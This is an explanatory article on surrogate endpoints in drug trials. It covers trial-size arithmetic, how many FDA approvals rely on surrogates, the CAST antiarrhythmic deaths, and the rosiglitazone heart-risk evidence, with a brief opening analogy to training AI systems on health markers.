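# Surrogate endpoints in medicine: when improving a health marker fails the patient, and what this means for AI

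## What is a surrogate endpoint, and why is one used?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the result patients hope for. Suppose a sixty-year-old woman feels well but has a blood pressure of 160. Her doctor prescribes a daily pill, and three months later the reading is 140, though she feels no different. She takes the pill to avoid a heart attack or a stroke. If she never has one, nobody will be able to tell whether the pill was the reason, so she and her doctor can only monitor her blood pressure.

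Drug companies and regulators are in much the same position, with more money at stake. They want to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks, but it is far quicker to find out whether it lowers a reading. The reading is often a good guide, but in several large trials patients' readings improved and more of the patients died. Anyone who trains an AI system to improve a health marker, or pays for one according to how much it improves the marker, faces the same problem.

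### Markers, outcomes and surrogates

A *marker*, or biomarker, is a laboratory value, physical sign or scan result that reflects the state of the body. Examples are cholesterol level and the size of a tumour on a scan. A *clinical outcome* is a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes it as an event that the patient is aware of and wants to avoid, such as death, loss of vision or the need for a ventilator.

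Robert Temple of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale in the United States, defined a *surrogate endpoint* as a laboratory value or physical sign "used as a substitute" for a clinically meaningful endpoint, one that directly measures "how a patient feels, functions or survives". Under this definition, a therapy that changes the surrogate is expected to change the clinical outcome too. People with high cholesterol have more heart attacks, but it doesn't follow that every drug that lowers cholesterol will prevent them. Researchers who use cholesterol as their endpoint are assuming that the drug they are testing will do so.

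The same measurement can be a marker in the clinic and a surrogate endpoint in a trial. Someone with type 1 diabetes measures blood sugar to work out how much insulin to inject, which is useful without any assumption about heart attacks. *Can measurements show if a treatment works?* (German Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, 2020) describes surrogates that stand in for other outcomes in trials: cholesterol for heart attacks, bone density for fractures, blood pressure for stroke, an irregular heartbeat for sudden cardiac death, and a tumour's response to treatment for survival and quality of life.

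Some measurements can serve as surrogates but also matter to patients directly. Researchers have used how much exercise patients with heart failure can manage as an early sign of whether a drug is helping, but being able to do more is also worth having in itself. Fleming and DeMets accept this, but add that patients and doctors could hardly decide on a drug for that reason without also knowing how it affects the risk of death.

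Philosophers distinguish between a *final end*, which a person wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental end*, which a person wants only because it leads to something else. For the woman with the pill, staying alive and keeping the use of her right arm are final ends, and a reading of 140 is an instrumental one. A lower reading is valuable to her only to the extent that it makes those outcomes more likely. If she learned that the pill lowered the reading but did nothing to prevent strokes or heart attacks, she would have no reason to take it. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an essay in favour of developing better surrogates, makes the same distinction. It says that clinical endpoints reflect outcomes that "matter intrinsically to patients", while a surrogate predicts the benefit but "is not itself the benefit".

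### Reading a trial's result

To find out whether a drug prevents deaths, researchers run a *randomised trial*. They assign patients at random to either the drug or a *placebo*, a dummy pill that looks the same, so any differences between the two groups at the start are due to chance. Some trials compare the drug with an existing treatment instead. Ideally, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment. The researchers then count the deaths in each group.

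Suppose 1,000 patients take the drug and 1,000 take the placebo, and within a year 40 die on the drug and 50 on the placebo. The risk of death is 4% on the drug and 5% on the placebo. It is correct to say that the drug lowers the risk by one percentage point or by a fifth, though a fifth sounds much bigger.

Medical papers usually report such a result as a ratio. The odds of dying are the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors. Here the odds are 40/960 with treatment and 50/950 without it, which gives an *odds ratio* of 0.79. The *hazard ratio* compares the rates at which patients still at risk die in each group over the whole follow-up, so it also takes account of when people died. Here it would be about 0.80. For either ratio, 1 means no difference, and a figure above 1 means more harm in the treated group.

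Ten fewer deaths might be luck. A *95% confidence interval* is a range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio of death rates. For 40 deaths against 50, the interval runs from roughly 0.53 to 1.2, so the drug might nearly halve the death rate or might raise it by a fifth. After a year, a trial of two thousand patients has not shown whether the drug prevents deaths.

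### The arithmetic of trial size

How many patients would settle it? Statisticians fix two things before a trial begins. If the drug does nothing, the chance of a false alarm should be no more than 5%, which is the *significance level*. If the drug works as well as hoped, the trial should have a good chance of detecting that, conventionally 80%, which is its *power*. Those choices put the figures 1.96 and 0.84 into the standard formula for the number of patients in each group. For a fall in yearly deaths from 5% to 4%:

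n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

That is about 13,400 patients in all, followed for a year. The formula divides by the square of the difference in death rates, so a smaller expected benefit requires a much larger trial. If the drug reduced deaths only to 4.5%, the trial would need about 28,000 patients in each group.

Now make blood pressure the endpoint. Suppose the drug shifts the average reading by half a standard deviation, the standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely readings vary from person to person. If it is 16 points, the drug lowers pressure by 8. The formula for comparing two averages gives:

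n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 63

So 126 patients will do instead of 13,400, and the researchers may have their answer within months.

The gap is so large because about 95 in every 100 patients survive the year whichever pill they take, so the comparison of deaths depends on the few hundred who don't. In the blood-pressure trial, researchers can measure a change in every patient. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) gives a further reason. Many factors affect how a patient feels, functions or survives, so any one treatment tends to have only a small effect on those outcomes, and detecting a small effect takes a large trial.

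In the 1990s, researchers tested whether finasteride could prevent prostate cancer. Fleming and DeMets wrote that a trial counting symptomatic disease or deaths could have needed more than 50,000 men. The researchers instead looked for cancer in a biopsy after seven years, or earlier if a doctor saw cause, and needed a third as many men. Fleming and DeMets were uneasy about this substitution because roughly 30% of men over fifty have a prostate cancer that causes no symptoms, while only 9% develop clinical disease and fewer than 3% die of it. A drug could therefore prevent many positive biopsies without preventing any clinical disease.

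Many new drugs now reach the market on trials too small to measure an effect on rare deaths. In *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Agents in 2024*, Sanchez, Wright and Agboola (2026) looked at 54 drugs and found a median of 193 participants. For 72% of the drugs, the FDA relied on a single pivotal trial, meaning a main trial used to support approval. If 193 people were split evenly between a drug and a placebo, and the death rate was 5% a year, about five people on placebo would die in the first year. A trial of that size may be enough for a disease that kills most patients quickly, but for high blood pressure it would be too small to measure an effect on deaths and would have to measure blood pressure instead.

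### How many approvals rest on surrogates

In cancer, most of them do. Three endpoints cover nearly all the recent approvals. *Overall survival* is the time until a patient dies of any cause, and it is a clinical outcome. *Progression-free survival* is the time until the cancer gets worse or the patient dies. *Response rate* is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports a count by Brian Shkabari and colleagues of 385 FDA approvals for adult cancers between 2006 and 2025, leaving out cancers of the blood. The shares by main endpoint were:

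| Main endpoint of the trial | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | 40% | 18.7% |
| Progression-free survival | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Response rate | 10% | 42.6% |

About three-quarters of the latest approvals therefore relied on one of the two surrogates. All of the growth came from approvals based on response rate, which Shkabari and colleagues consider the weaker guide to survival. Trial design may partly explain this growth. Approvals that relied on single-arm trials, which have no control group, rose from 12.9% to 37.2% over the same period. Without a control group, it is very hard to tell how long patients would have lived without the treatment. Tumours seldom shrink on their own, however, so shrinkage can usually be attributed to the treatment.

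Most of these approvals were not provisional. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that accelerated approval, the FDA's provisional route for drugs with promising surrogate results, accounted for only 29% of cancer approvals between 2006 and 2023.

For drugs of all kinds, the counts are older and the share is lower. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* (Mitra-Majumdar, Gunter and colleagues, 2022) found that 28 of the 49 new drugs of 2020, or 57%, had at least one pivotal trial with a surrogate as its main endpoint. Cancer drugs raised the overall share, with 16 of 17 having such a trial, compared with 12 of the 32 other drugs. Earlier counts cited in the paper were 44% for 2005 to 2012 and nearly 60% for 2015 to 2017, so the overall share seems to have risen and then levelled off. For *FDA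 Approved — And Ineffective*, the journalists Lenzer and Brownlee (2025) reviewed all 429 drugs approved from 2013 to 2022 with a team of medical experts, and also put the share at more than half, with 81% for cancer drugs. Europe looks similar. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* cites recent reviews which found that more than half of approvals by the FDA and its European counterpart were based on surrogates.

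The share is higher among drugs that the FDA has designated as breakthrough therapies. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2024), in *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*, counted 157 such approvals through the end of 2023, and 113 of them (72%) had only surrogates as main endpoints. This test is stricter than the one Mitra-Majumdar and colleagues used, because a drug with even one clinical outcome among its main endpoints is left out of the 113. The counts aren't exactly comparable, but a fair reading is that a little over half of all new drugs and at least three-quarters of new cancer drugs are approved based on surrogate endpoints.

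### The case for surrogates

The early HIV drugs are the best example of why surrogates are used. Doctors knew that the number of certain immune cells in the blood fell as the disease advanced, and trials showed that the drugs raised it again. No trial had yet shown that fewer people went on to develop AIDS or die of it, but regulators approved the drugs because the disease moved fast and there was no other treatment. Even the German institute, which is generally wary of surrogates, considers this a sensible use, provided that trials with patient outcomes follow as soon as possible. *Addressing clinical uncertainties in ATMP reimbursement*, which deals with gene and cell therapies, makes the ethical argument that when a condition is life-threatening, waiting for long-term results may put patients at unnecessary risk. If the disease is rare, there may also not be 13,400 patients to study.

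In cancer, using surrogates shortens clinical development by about 11 months compared with waiting for overall survival, according to an estimate that Dawoud, Naci and colleagues (2021) cite in *Raising the bar for using surrogate endpoints in drug regulation*. That is a long time for someone with an advanced tumour, but less than the sample-size arithmetic might suggest, because researchers can measure survival quickly when patients die soon. Dawoud and colleagues conclude that regulators should reserve surrogates for chronic diseases, where the clinical outcome may take many years to appear, and refuse them where it appears quickly. On that view, surrogates are often harder to justify in cancer, the field that relies on them most, than in chronic disease.

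Surrogates also make possible some trials that nobody would otherwise run. Companies patent drugs around the time they discover them, so every year of testing leaves one year less of protected sales. The Institute for Progress cites a 2015 study of private research spending on cancer. Blood cancers, where 92% of approvals used short-term surrogates, attracted 112% more investment than solid tumours, where 53% did. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by between 7% and 23%. Blood cancers and solid tumours differ in many other ways, so surrogates probably don't account for the whole gap, and more investment doesn't necessarily mean better treatment. But it is hard to doubt that long trials discourage investment. A company with a twenty-year patent will not pay for a twenty-year trial, so treatments for the early stages of slow diseases are the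 most likely to be neglected.

DeMets and colleagues count blood pressure as a validated surrogate in trials of drugs that lower it, but warn that validation for one class of drugs may not carry over to another. The woman with the reading of 140 can be fairly confident in blood pressure as a surrogate, provided her pill belongs to a class that researchers have tested for its effect on strokes and heart attacks.

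A small trial cannot show that a drug is killing people unless it kills a great many. With 63 patients in each group and a death rate of 5% a year, about three people on placebo would die in a year. If the drug doubled the death rate, about six of those taking it would die, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Detecting even a doubling takes about 430 patients in each group. Doctors were already prescribing certain drugs widely because they suppressed irregular heartbeats when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which counted deaths, found more deaths among the patients who took the drugs.

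## What did the CAST trial find?

Each heartbeat normally begins with an electrical signal in the upper part of the heart. After a heart attack, the lower chambers, or *ventricles*, often fire early on their own, and the patient feels a skipped beat or nothing at all. These premature beats worried cardiologists because patients who had many of them were more likely to die suddenly. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry for the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 8% to 15% of patients died in the year after a heart attack, about half of them suddenly. According to Fleming and DeMets, people with irregular ventricular rhythms had almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications.

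Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the premature beats well. Mike Lauer, a cardiologist and official at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), described the reasoning at the time in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). Premature beats meant a higher risk of sudden death, so drugs that suppressed them were expected to lower that risk.

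The FDA had approved encainide and flecainide for life-threatening arrhythmias, and for milder arrhythmias that caused symptoms if the doctor thought the benefit was worth the risk. Doctors prescribed them well beyond these uses, and Maloney (1989) wrote in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that both had become extremely popular for suppressing benign premature beats. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking either drug in April 1989. Fleming and DeMets give a similar figure for yearly use of all three CAST drugs, but the third, moricizine, was still experimental in 1989.

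No trial had shown that suppressing premature beats saved lives. Beta-blockers did reduce deaths after a heart attack, but they act on the heart in many other ways. According to the registry entry, trials of other antiarrhythmic drugs had found no significant benefit, and several had not found even a favourable trend. But most of those trials were small and had not selected patients with frequent premature beats, so their results could reasonably be discounted. Lauer recalls that many doctors thought a placebo trial would be unethical because it seemed obvious that the drugs worked. That objection would hold only if doctors already knew that the drugs prevented deaths, and the evidence showed only that they prevented premature beats.

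### How the researchers chose their patients

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute first ran a pilot study with about 500 patients. It confirmed that the drugs suppressed the abnormal heartbeats and that patients would keep taking them, but it was too small to measure an effect on deaths. The full trial began enrolling in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a target of 4,400 patients.

To qualify, a patient needed at least six premature beats an hour on a portable heart monitor, according to the trial's first publication, *Preliminary report* (1989). Fleming and DeMets give the threshold as ten, perhaps confusing the trial with the pilot study, which used ten according to Pratt, Hallstrom and colleagues in *Avoiding interpretive pitfalls when assessing arrhythmia suppression after myocardial infarction*. The patient's *ejection fraction*, the share of its blood that the main pumping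 chamber pushes out with each beat, also had to be no higher than 55% within 90 days of the heart attack, or 40% after that. The researchers excluded anyone whose arrhythmia caused severe symptoms.

The doctors first tried the drugs on every patient in an *open-label* phase, in which both doctor and patient knew what the patient was taking. According to the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a patient could continue only if a drug reduced premature beats by at least 80% and runs of several rapid beats by at least 90%. Of the 2,309 patients recruited by the end of March 1989, 1,727 (75%) qualified. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to the drug that had worked or to a matching placebo.

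Every patient who received a drug in the randomised phase had therefore already had their abnormal beats greatly reduced by it. If these patients fared badly, the reason could not be that the drug had failed to suppress the beats. The patients on placebo had also responded to a drug in the open-label phase, so the two groups were alike. However, nobody took a placebo during the open-label phase, so if a drug killed people in their first days on it, the comparison would not include those deaths.

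### The deaths

On 11 April 1989 a safety board, independent of the investigators and the manufacturers, reviewed the interim data. Patients had been in the randomised phase for ten months on average. More than twice as many had died on encainide or flecainide as on placebo, and the researchers stopped giving both drugs that month.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Interim count, 1989: patients | 730 | 725 |
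| Deaths from arrhythmia, plus cardiac arrests that patients survived | 33 | 9 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 | 22 |
| Final count, 1991: patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 | 26 |

Fleming and DeMets call the 33 and 9 events "sudden deaths", but the counts in *Preliminary report* include patients whom doctors revived. The relative risk was 3.6 for these events (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 8.5) and 2.5 for deaths from any cause (1.6 to 4.5). Both intervals are well above 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the higher risk.

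In the final count, 8.3% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent. Other heart problems, mostly shock after another heart attack, killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo. Causes unrelated to the heart killed 3 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo.

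The trial's death rates may not apply to many of the 200,000 people taking the drugs, because those people had never had a heart attack and took the drugs for rhythm problems in the heart's upper chambers. An estimate of more than 9,000 deaths in ten months, which comes from applying one death in 21 to all 200,000, could therefore be wrong.

Most doctors learned of the result from the newspapers. The *New York Times* put it on the front page on 26 April, and Maloney describes frightened patients calling doctors who knew no more than they did. Lauer writes that cardiologists remember where they were when they heard the result, as other people remember hearing of President Kennedy's assassination. The full paper came out on 10 August.

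### Moricizine and the first two weeks

Moricizine had shown no significant excess of deaths by April 1989, so the researchers continued with it alone in a trial they called CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains how they changed the protocol to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. Every patient now had to be within 90 days of a heart attack and have an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The researchers also allowed a higher dose, and they gave some patients a placebo from the first days so that they could compare the drug's early effects with placebo, which the original design had not allowed.

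According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010), the researchers stopped the trial early because patients died at a higher rate in their first 14 days on moricizine. Among those who went on to long-term treatment, 49 on moricizine and 42 on placebo died of arrhythmia or had a cardiac arrest from it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers also calculated that they had less than an 8% chance of finding a survival benefit if they finished the trial.

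Epstein, Hallstrom and colleagues (1993), in *Mortality following ventricular arrhythmia suppression by encainide, flecainide, and moricizine*, combined the results for all three drugs, as originally planned. One year after randomisation, 90% of patients on a drug were alive, compared with 95% on placebo. Epstein and colleagues concluded that doctors should abandon treatment designed solely to suppress these arrhythmias.

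### How an antiarrhythmic drug can cause an arrhythmia

The most likely explanation is that the drugs triggered dangerous heart rhythms by slowing the heart's electrical signals. A heartbeat spreads through the muscle as an electrical wave, which depends on sodium flowing into each cell through channels in its surface. Encainide, flecainide and moricizine block those channels and so slow the wave. In a healthy heart, the wave passes through once and dies out, because muscle that has just fired cannot fire again for a fraction of a second. But if the wave moves slowly through a damaged patch, the muscle on the far side may have recovered by the time the wave emerges. The wave can then set off that muscle again and keep circling, which is known as *re-entry*. Re-entry can drive the ventricles so fast that they stop pumping blood.

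According to Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, re-entry, in which an electrical wave keeps circling a loop of heart muscle, is possible only if the loop is longer than the stretch of muscle that cannot fire at any moment. The length of that stretch is the wave's speed multiplied by the muscle's recovery time. If the wave travels at 50 centimetres a second and the muscle takes a quarter of a second to recover, the length is 12.5 centimetres, too long for an 8-centimetre loop around a scar. If a drug slows the wave to 20 centimetres a second, the length falls to 5 centimetres and the wave can circle. Flecainide slows the wave, but it also lengthens the recovery time somewhat, which makes re-entry less likely. The balance between the two effects depends on the state of the muscle.

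That balance seems to be worst in muscle short of oxygen, a condition called *ischaemia*. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reviews experiments on dogs in which flecainide provoked dangerous rhythms during acute ischaemia at about a twentieth of the concentration needed in dogs whose heart attacks had healed. The lower concentration was within the range that doctors aim for in patients. The usual result was ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver and pump no blood.

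In *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995) counted three kinds of event in the CAST data: new or worsening angina, non-fatal heart attacks, and cardiac deaths or arrests. The totals were almost the same, with 131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo, but 55 of the events on the drugs were fatal, compared with 17 on placebo. They infer that the drugs turned episodes of ischaemia that patients would have survived into fatal ones, without causing more episodes. This inference assumes that the sudden deaths began with ischaemia, which nobody had observed directly.

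Anderson, Platia and colleagues (1994), in *Interaction of baseline characteristics with the hazard of encainide, flecainide, and moricizine*, found a further clue in the type of heart attack patients had had. Some heart attacks leave a mark called a Q wave on the heart's electrical trace. Heart attacks without a Q wave often leave more living muscle with a poor blood supply. Encainide and flecainide raised the death rate 7.9-fold after heart attacks without a Q wave, and 1.8-fold after those with one. Anderson and colleagues tested many patient characteristics, and some will show a difference by chance, but this difference fits the animal experiments. They did not find the same pattern with moricizine, so the three drugs may not all have killed in the same way.

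If the ischaemia account is right, the heart monitor could not have detected the danger. It correctly showed fewer premature beats on an ordinary day, but the danger would come during the next episode of ischaemia, which might be months away. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, note that the excess deaths from encainide and flecainide continued throughout the follow-up. The harm would then be an *off-target effect*, meaning an effect on the patient that does not act through the marker.

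### Why nobody had noticed

Before CAST, the manufacturers had data on more than 3,000 patients who had taken encainide or flecainide. Pratt and Moye report that the data showed no sign of the danger. Two features of the patients help explain how so many deaths could go unnoticed.

Patients whose premature beats are easy to suppress are at lower risk to begin with. Across CAST and CAST-II, the 1,778 patients whose beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower rate of arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than the 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress. After adjustment for differences such as earlier heart failure, the gap was still about a third. A doctor who compared patients who responded to a drug with those who didn't would therefore have seen the responders live longer, and would naturally have credited the drug even if it was killing some of them.

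The other difficulty was that the death rate on the drugs looked ordinary. About 10% of the treated patients died within a year, and the registry entry gives 8% to 15% as the normal range after a heart attack. Pratt and Moye found that the placebo group, surprisingly, died of arrhythmia about as rarely as heart attack patients with no ventricular arrhythmia. The researchers had admitted only patients who responded to a drug, which selected people with a good outlook, and they could not have known how good without a placebo group.

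### Quinidine and lidocaine

Quinidine, a much older drug, helps keep the heartbeat regular in people who have had atrial fibrillation, a disorganised rhythm of the upper chambers. Fleming and DeMets cite a meta-analysis that pooled six trials of quinidine. After a year, 50% of patients on quinidine still had a normal rhythm, compared with 25% of those not taking it, but 2.9% of the quinidine patients had died, compared with 0.8% of the others. The trials had only 808 patients in total, so if the groups were about equal in size, the mortality result rests on roughly 12 deaths against 3. A later pooled analysis, published by HCPLive (2006), also associated quinidine's class of drugs with higher mortality. Unlike the premature beats in CAST, atrial fibrillation can make people feel ill, so a normal rhythm is a benefit in itself, but Fleming and DeMets judge that it did not justify the added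 risk of death.

Lidocaine may also have raised the death rate, but unlike with encainide and flecainide, this has not been proven. Hospitals used to inject it in the first hours after a suspected heart attack to prevent dangerous ventricular rhythms. Fleming and DeMets report that it reduced the risk of one such rhythm, ventricular tachycardia, by a third while the death rate rose by a third. But Cochrane's *Prophylactic lidocaine for myocardial infarction*, a review of 37 trials, describes considerable uncertainty about the effect on deaths.

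### Which treatments the result covers

CAST tested three drugs in people who had survived a heart attack and whose premature beats caused few or no symptoms. The trial does not show that the beats are harmless, or that suppressing them caused the deaths. Any treatment that suppresses the beats will also have other effects, so no trial can test suppression alone. Having fewer premature beats could have helped patients in CAST slightly, but less than re-entry harmed them.

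Some other treatments for arrhythmia have done better, while others have done as badly. Implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart out of a fatal rhythm, save lives in high-risk patients. Lane and Tinker report that 5.0% of heart attack survivors died on d-sotalol, which blocks potassium channels instead of sodium channels, compared with 3.1% on placebo. Amiodarone, which acts on several channels, reduced deaths from arrhythmia by 35% over 21 months in one group of heart attack survivors. Just as many patients died overall, so a drop in arrhythmic deaths doesn't always mean that a drug saves lives.

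Flecainide is still used, mainly for atrial fibrillation in people with otherwise healthy hearts. Guidelines advise against it for almost anyone with structural heart disease. In *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) argue that CAST does not justify such broad advice. At least a third of the CAST patients had received no treatment to reopen or bypass a blocked artery, so many probably still had ischaemia. Patients today usually get such treatment. They cite a comparison of matched patients with atrial fibrillation and stable coronary disease, in which 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3% of those on drugs such as amiodarone. But in another cohort, patients with obstructed arteries did much worse on drugs in flecainide's class than on sotalol.

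Doctors chose each patient's treatment in both comparisons, and may well have given flecainide to healthier patients in ways that matching could not correct. Similar comparisons also made the drugs look safe before 1989. Karakasis and colleagues accept that the newer findings are not strong enough to change practice. Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues (2025), in *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, are more confident that selected patients can take flecainide safely, but they too call for randomised trials.

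## Did lowering blood glucose harm patients with diabetes?

Encainide and flecainide more than doubled the death rate, so a single trial was enough to show that they were harmful. The evidence about lowering blood glucose is much less clear. In 2007 two researchers reported that people taking rosiglitazone, a popular diabetes drug, had more heart attacks. In 2008 doctors stopped the part of the ACCORD trial in which they used whatever drugs it took to bring patients' glucose close to normal, because more of those patients had died than in the comparison group. These findings concern different dangers, though people often cite both as proof that lowering glucose can kill. Rosiglitazone might damage the heart in a way unrelated to lowering glucose. In ACCORD the danger might come from aiming for a very low glucose level, whichever drugs doctors use.

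### What HbA1c measures

Glucose in the blood sticks to haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. *HbA1c* is the percentage of haemoglobin that has glucose attached. Red blood cells live for about three months, so HbA1c reflects a patient's average glucose over that period, and a large lunch before the test barely changes it. People without diabetes usually have an HbA1c below 6%.

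American Medical News (2009) reported that until December 2008, manufacturers only had to show that a new diabetes drug reduced blood glucose. The FDA had good evidence for accepting this. Its draft guidance, *Diabetes Mellitus* (2023), cites two large randomised trials, one in type 1 diabetes (1993) and the UK Prospective Diabetes Study (UKPDS, 1998) in type 2. In both, lowering blood glucose more intensively reduced damage to the small blood vessels, which can lead to blindness or kidney failure. The FDA therefore treats HbA1c as a validated surrogate for this kind of damage and doesn't ask companies to confirm the benefit after approval.

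More than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes are from cardiovascular causes, mainly heart attacks and strokes, which come from disease in the large vessels. In observational studies, each extra percentage point of HbA1c is associated with an 18% higher risk of cardiovascular events and a 12% to 14% higher risk of death. But the intensive treatment in UKPDS had no significant effect on either. The FDA had validated HbA1c as a surrogate for eye and kidney disease, and doctors hoped it would work for heart disease too.

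Trials of some glucose-lowering drugs had already raised doubts about their safety. In a trial published in 1970, patients who took tolbutamide for five to eight years died of cardiovascular causes at about two and a half times the rate of patients on diet alone, although total deaths did not rise significantly (FDA, 2018). Muraglitazar lowered glucose but never reached the market. In its trials, 1.5% of patients taking the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.7% of the controls.

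### Rosiglitazone and the 42 trials

Rosiglitazone makes the body more sensitive to insulin by switching on a protein that controls dozens of genes. The FDA approved it in 1999, and by 2006 its sales had reached about $3.3 billion a year. Nobody had run a trial large enough to show how it affected the heart. In *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, Nissen and Wolski (2007) tried to find out by combining 42 smaller trials, many of them unpublished, from the manufacturer's website and FDA documents.

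They counted 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among 12,283 controls. Cardiovascular disease killed 39 of the patients on rosiglitazone and 22 of the controls. The odds ratio was 1.43 for heart attack (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98) and 1.64 for cardiovascular death (0.98 to 2.74).

The raw heart attack rates, 0.55% on rosiglitazone and 0.59% in the control groups, make rosiglitazone look slightly better, but they are misleading because the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients. In ADOPT, a long trial, twice as many patients took an older drug as took rosiglitazone, while in the short trials most patients took rosiglitazone. Patients in a long trial have more time to have a heart attack, so the larger share of long-trial patients in the control groups raised the control rate. Nissen and Wolski avoided this problem by comparing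 the two groups within each trial and then combining the results.

Nissen and Wolski acknowledged the weaknesses of their data. The trials were mostly small and short. Researchers had designed them to measure glucose, and in most of them had not checked each reported heart attack against a common definition. There were so few events that reclassifying a handful could change the result. For deaths from any cause, they found an odds ratio of 1.18, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.55.

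Other researchers soon got different results from similar data, particularly for deaths. Nissen and Wolski had left out trials in which nobody had a heart attack or died of a cardiovascular cause, because a ratio cannot be calculated from zero events. NEJM Journal Watch describes a reanalysis that handled this problem in several ways and estimated the increase in cardiovascular death at 17% to 51%, instead of 64%. A review, *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, notes that other meta-analyses did not find an increase in cardiovascular death, and that the increase in heart attacks was no longer significant after some statistical corrections.

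Singh and Loke were among those who still thought rosiglitazone endangered the heart. Their meta-analysis pooled four longer trials with 14,291 patients. *Thiazolidinediones*, a later review, reports that this meta-analysis found 42% more heart attacks and about twice as much heart failure on rosiglitazone, but no increase in cardiovascular deaths (relative risk 0.90). In a response printed with Friedrich's *Rosiglitazone*, another reanalysis, Singh and Loke argued that the increase in heart attacks was similar regardless of the method used.

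### What the RECORD trial added

European regulators refused to authorise rosiglitazone in 1999. They authorised it the next year and asked for a trial of its long-term effects on the heart. The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), paid for the trial, which was called RECORD. *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2009) reports the results. The trial had 4,447 patients already taking one of two older drugs, metformin or a sulphonylurea. The researchers randomly assigned them to add either rosiglitazone or the other older drug, and followed them for five and a half years on average.

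The main outcome, cardiovascular death or hospital admission for a cardiovascular cause, occurred in 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 in the control group. HbA1c was lower on rosiglitazone after five years, but 61 patients taking it died of heart failure or were admitted to hospital with it, compared with 29 in the control group. In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up in the body. Rosiglitazone makes the body retain fluid, which gives the heart more blood to pump. The drug also raised the risk of fractures, mainly in women.

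Critics doubted that the researchers had found all the heart attacks. *Rosiglitazone, marketing, and medical science* (2010) quotes an editorial that called the event rate "exceptionally low" and congressional investigators who concluded that GSK had known for years that the trial was too small. If the researchers had missed events at random in both groups, the ratio would still be about right, but less precise. But RECORD was open-label, which may have influenced the events that doctors reported.

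That objection is weaker for deaths, which are hard to overlook. At the end, the researchers knew for 97% of the patients whether they were alive. In all, 136 patients had died in the rosiglitazone group and 157 in the control group.

In 2010 Europe suspended rosiglitazone, and the FDA began restricting it so tightly that patients could get it only from specialist mail-order pharmacies. The FDA also had the Duke Clinical Research Institute re-examine the data from the RECORD trial. Duke's review confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*, and in 2013 the FDA lifted the restrictions. Nissen objected that GSK had supplied the files and that a review could not fix a trial in which doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting, according to an NEJM (2013) blog.

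### What the patient records show

GSK later gave outside researchers access to the records of individual patients. Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, used them to analyse 33 trials with 21,156 patients. For 29 trials, they compared the records with GSK's published summaries. The records contained more heart attacks than the summaries in 26 trials and fewer cardiovascular deaths in five.

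| Risk on rosiglitazone (95% interval) | Nissen and Wolski | RECORD | Wallach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | not reported | 2.10 (1.35–3.27) | 1.54 (1.14–2.09) |
| Heart attack | 1.43 (1.03–1.98) | 1.14 (0.80–1.63) | 1.17 (0.92–1.51) |
| Cardiovascular death | 1.64 (0.98–2.74) | 0.84 (0.59–1.18) | 1.15 (0.55–2.41) |

The RECORD figures are hazard ratios and the others are odds ratios, but for events this rare the two are nearly the same.

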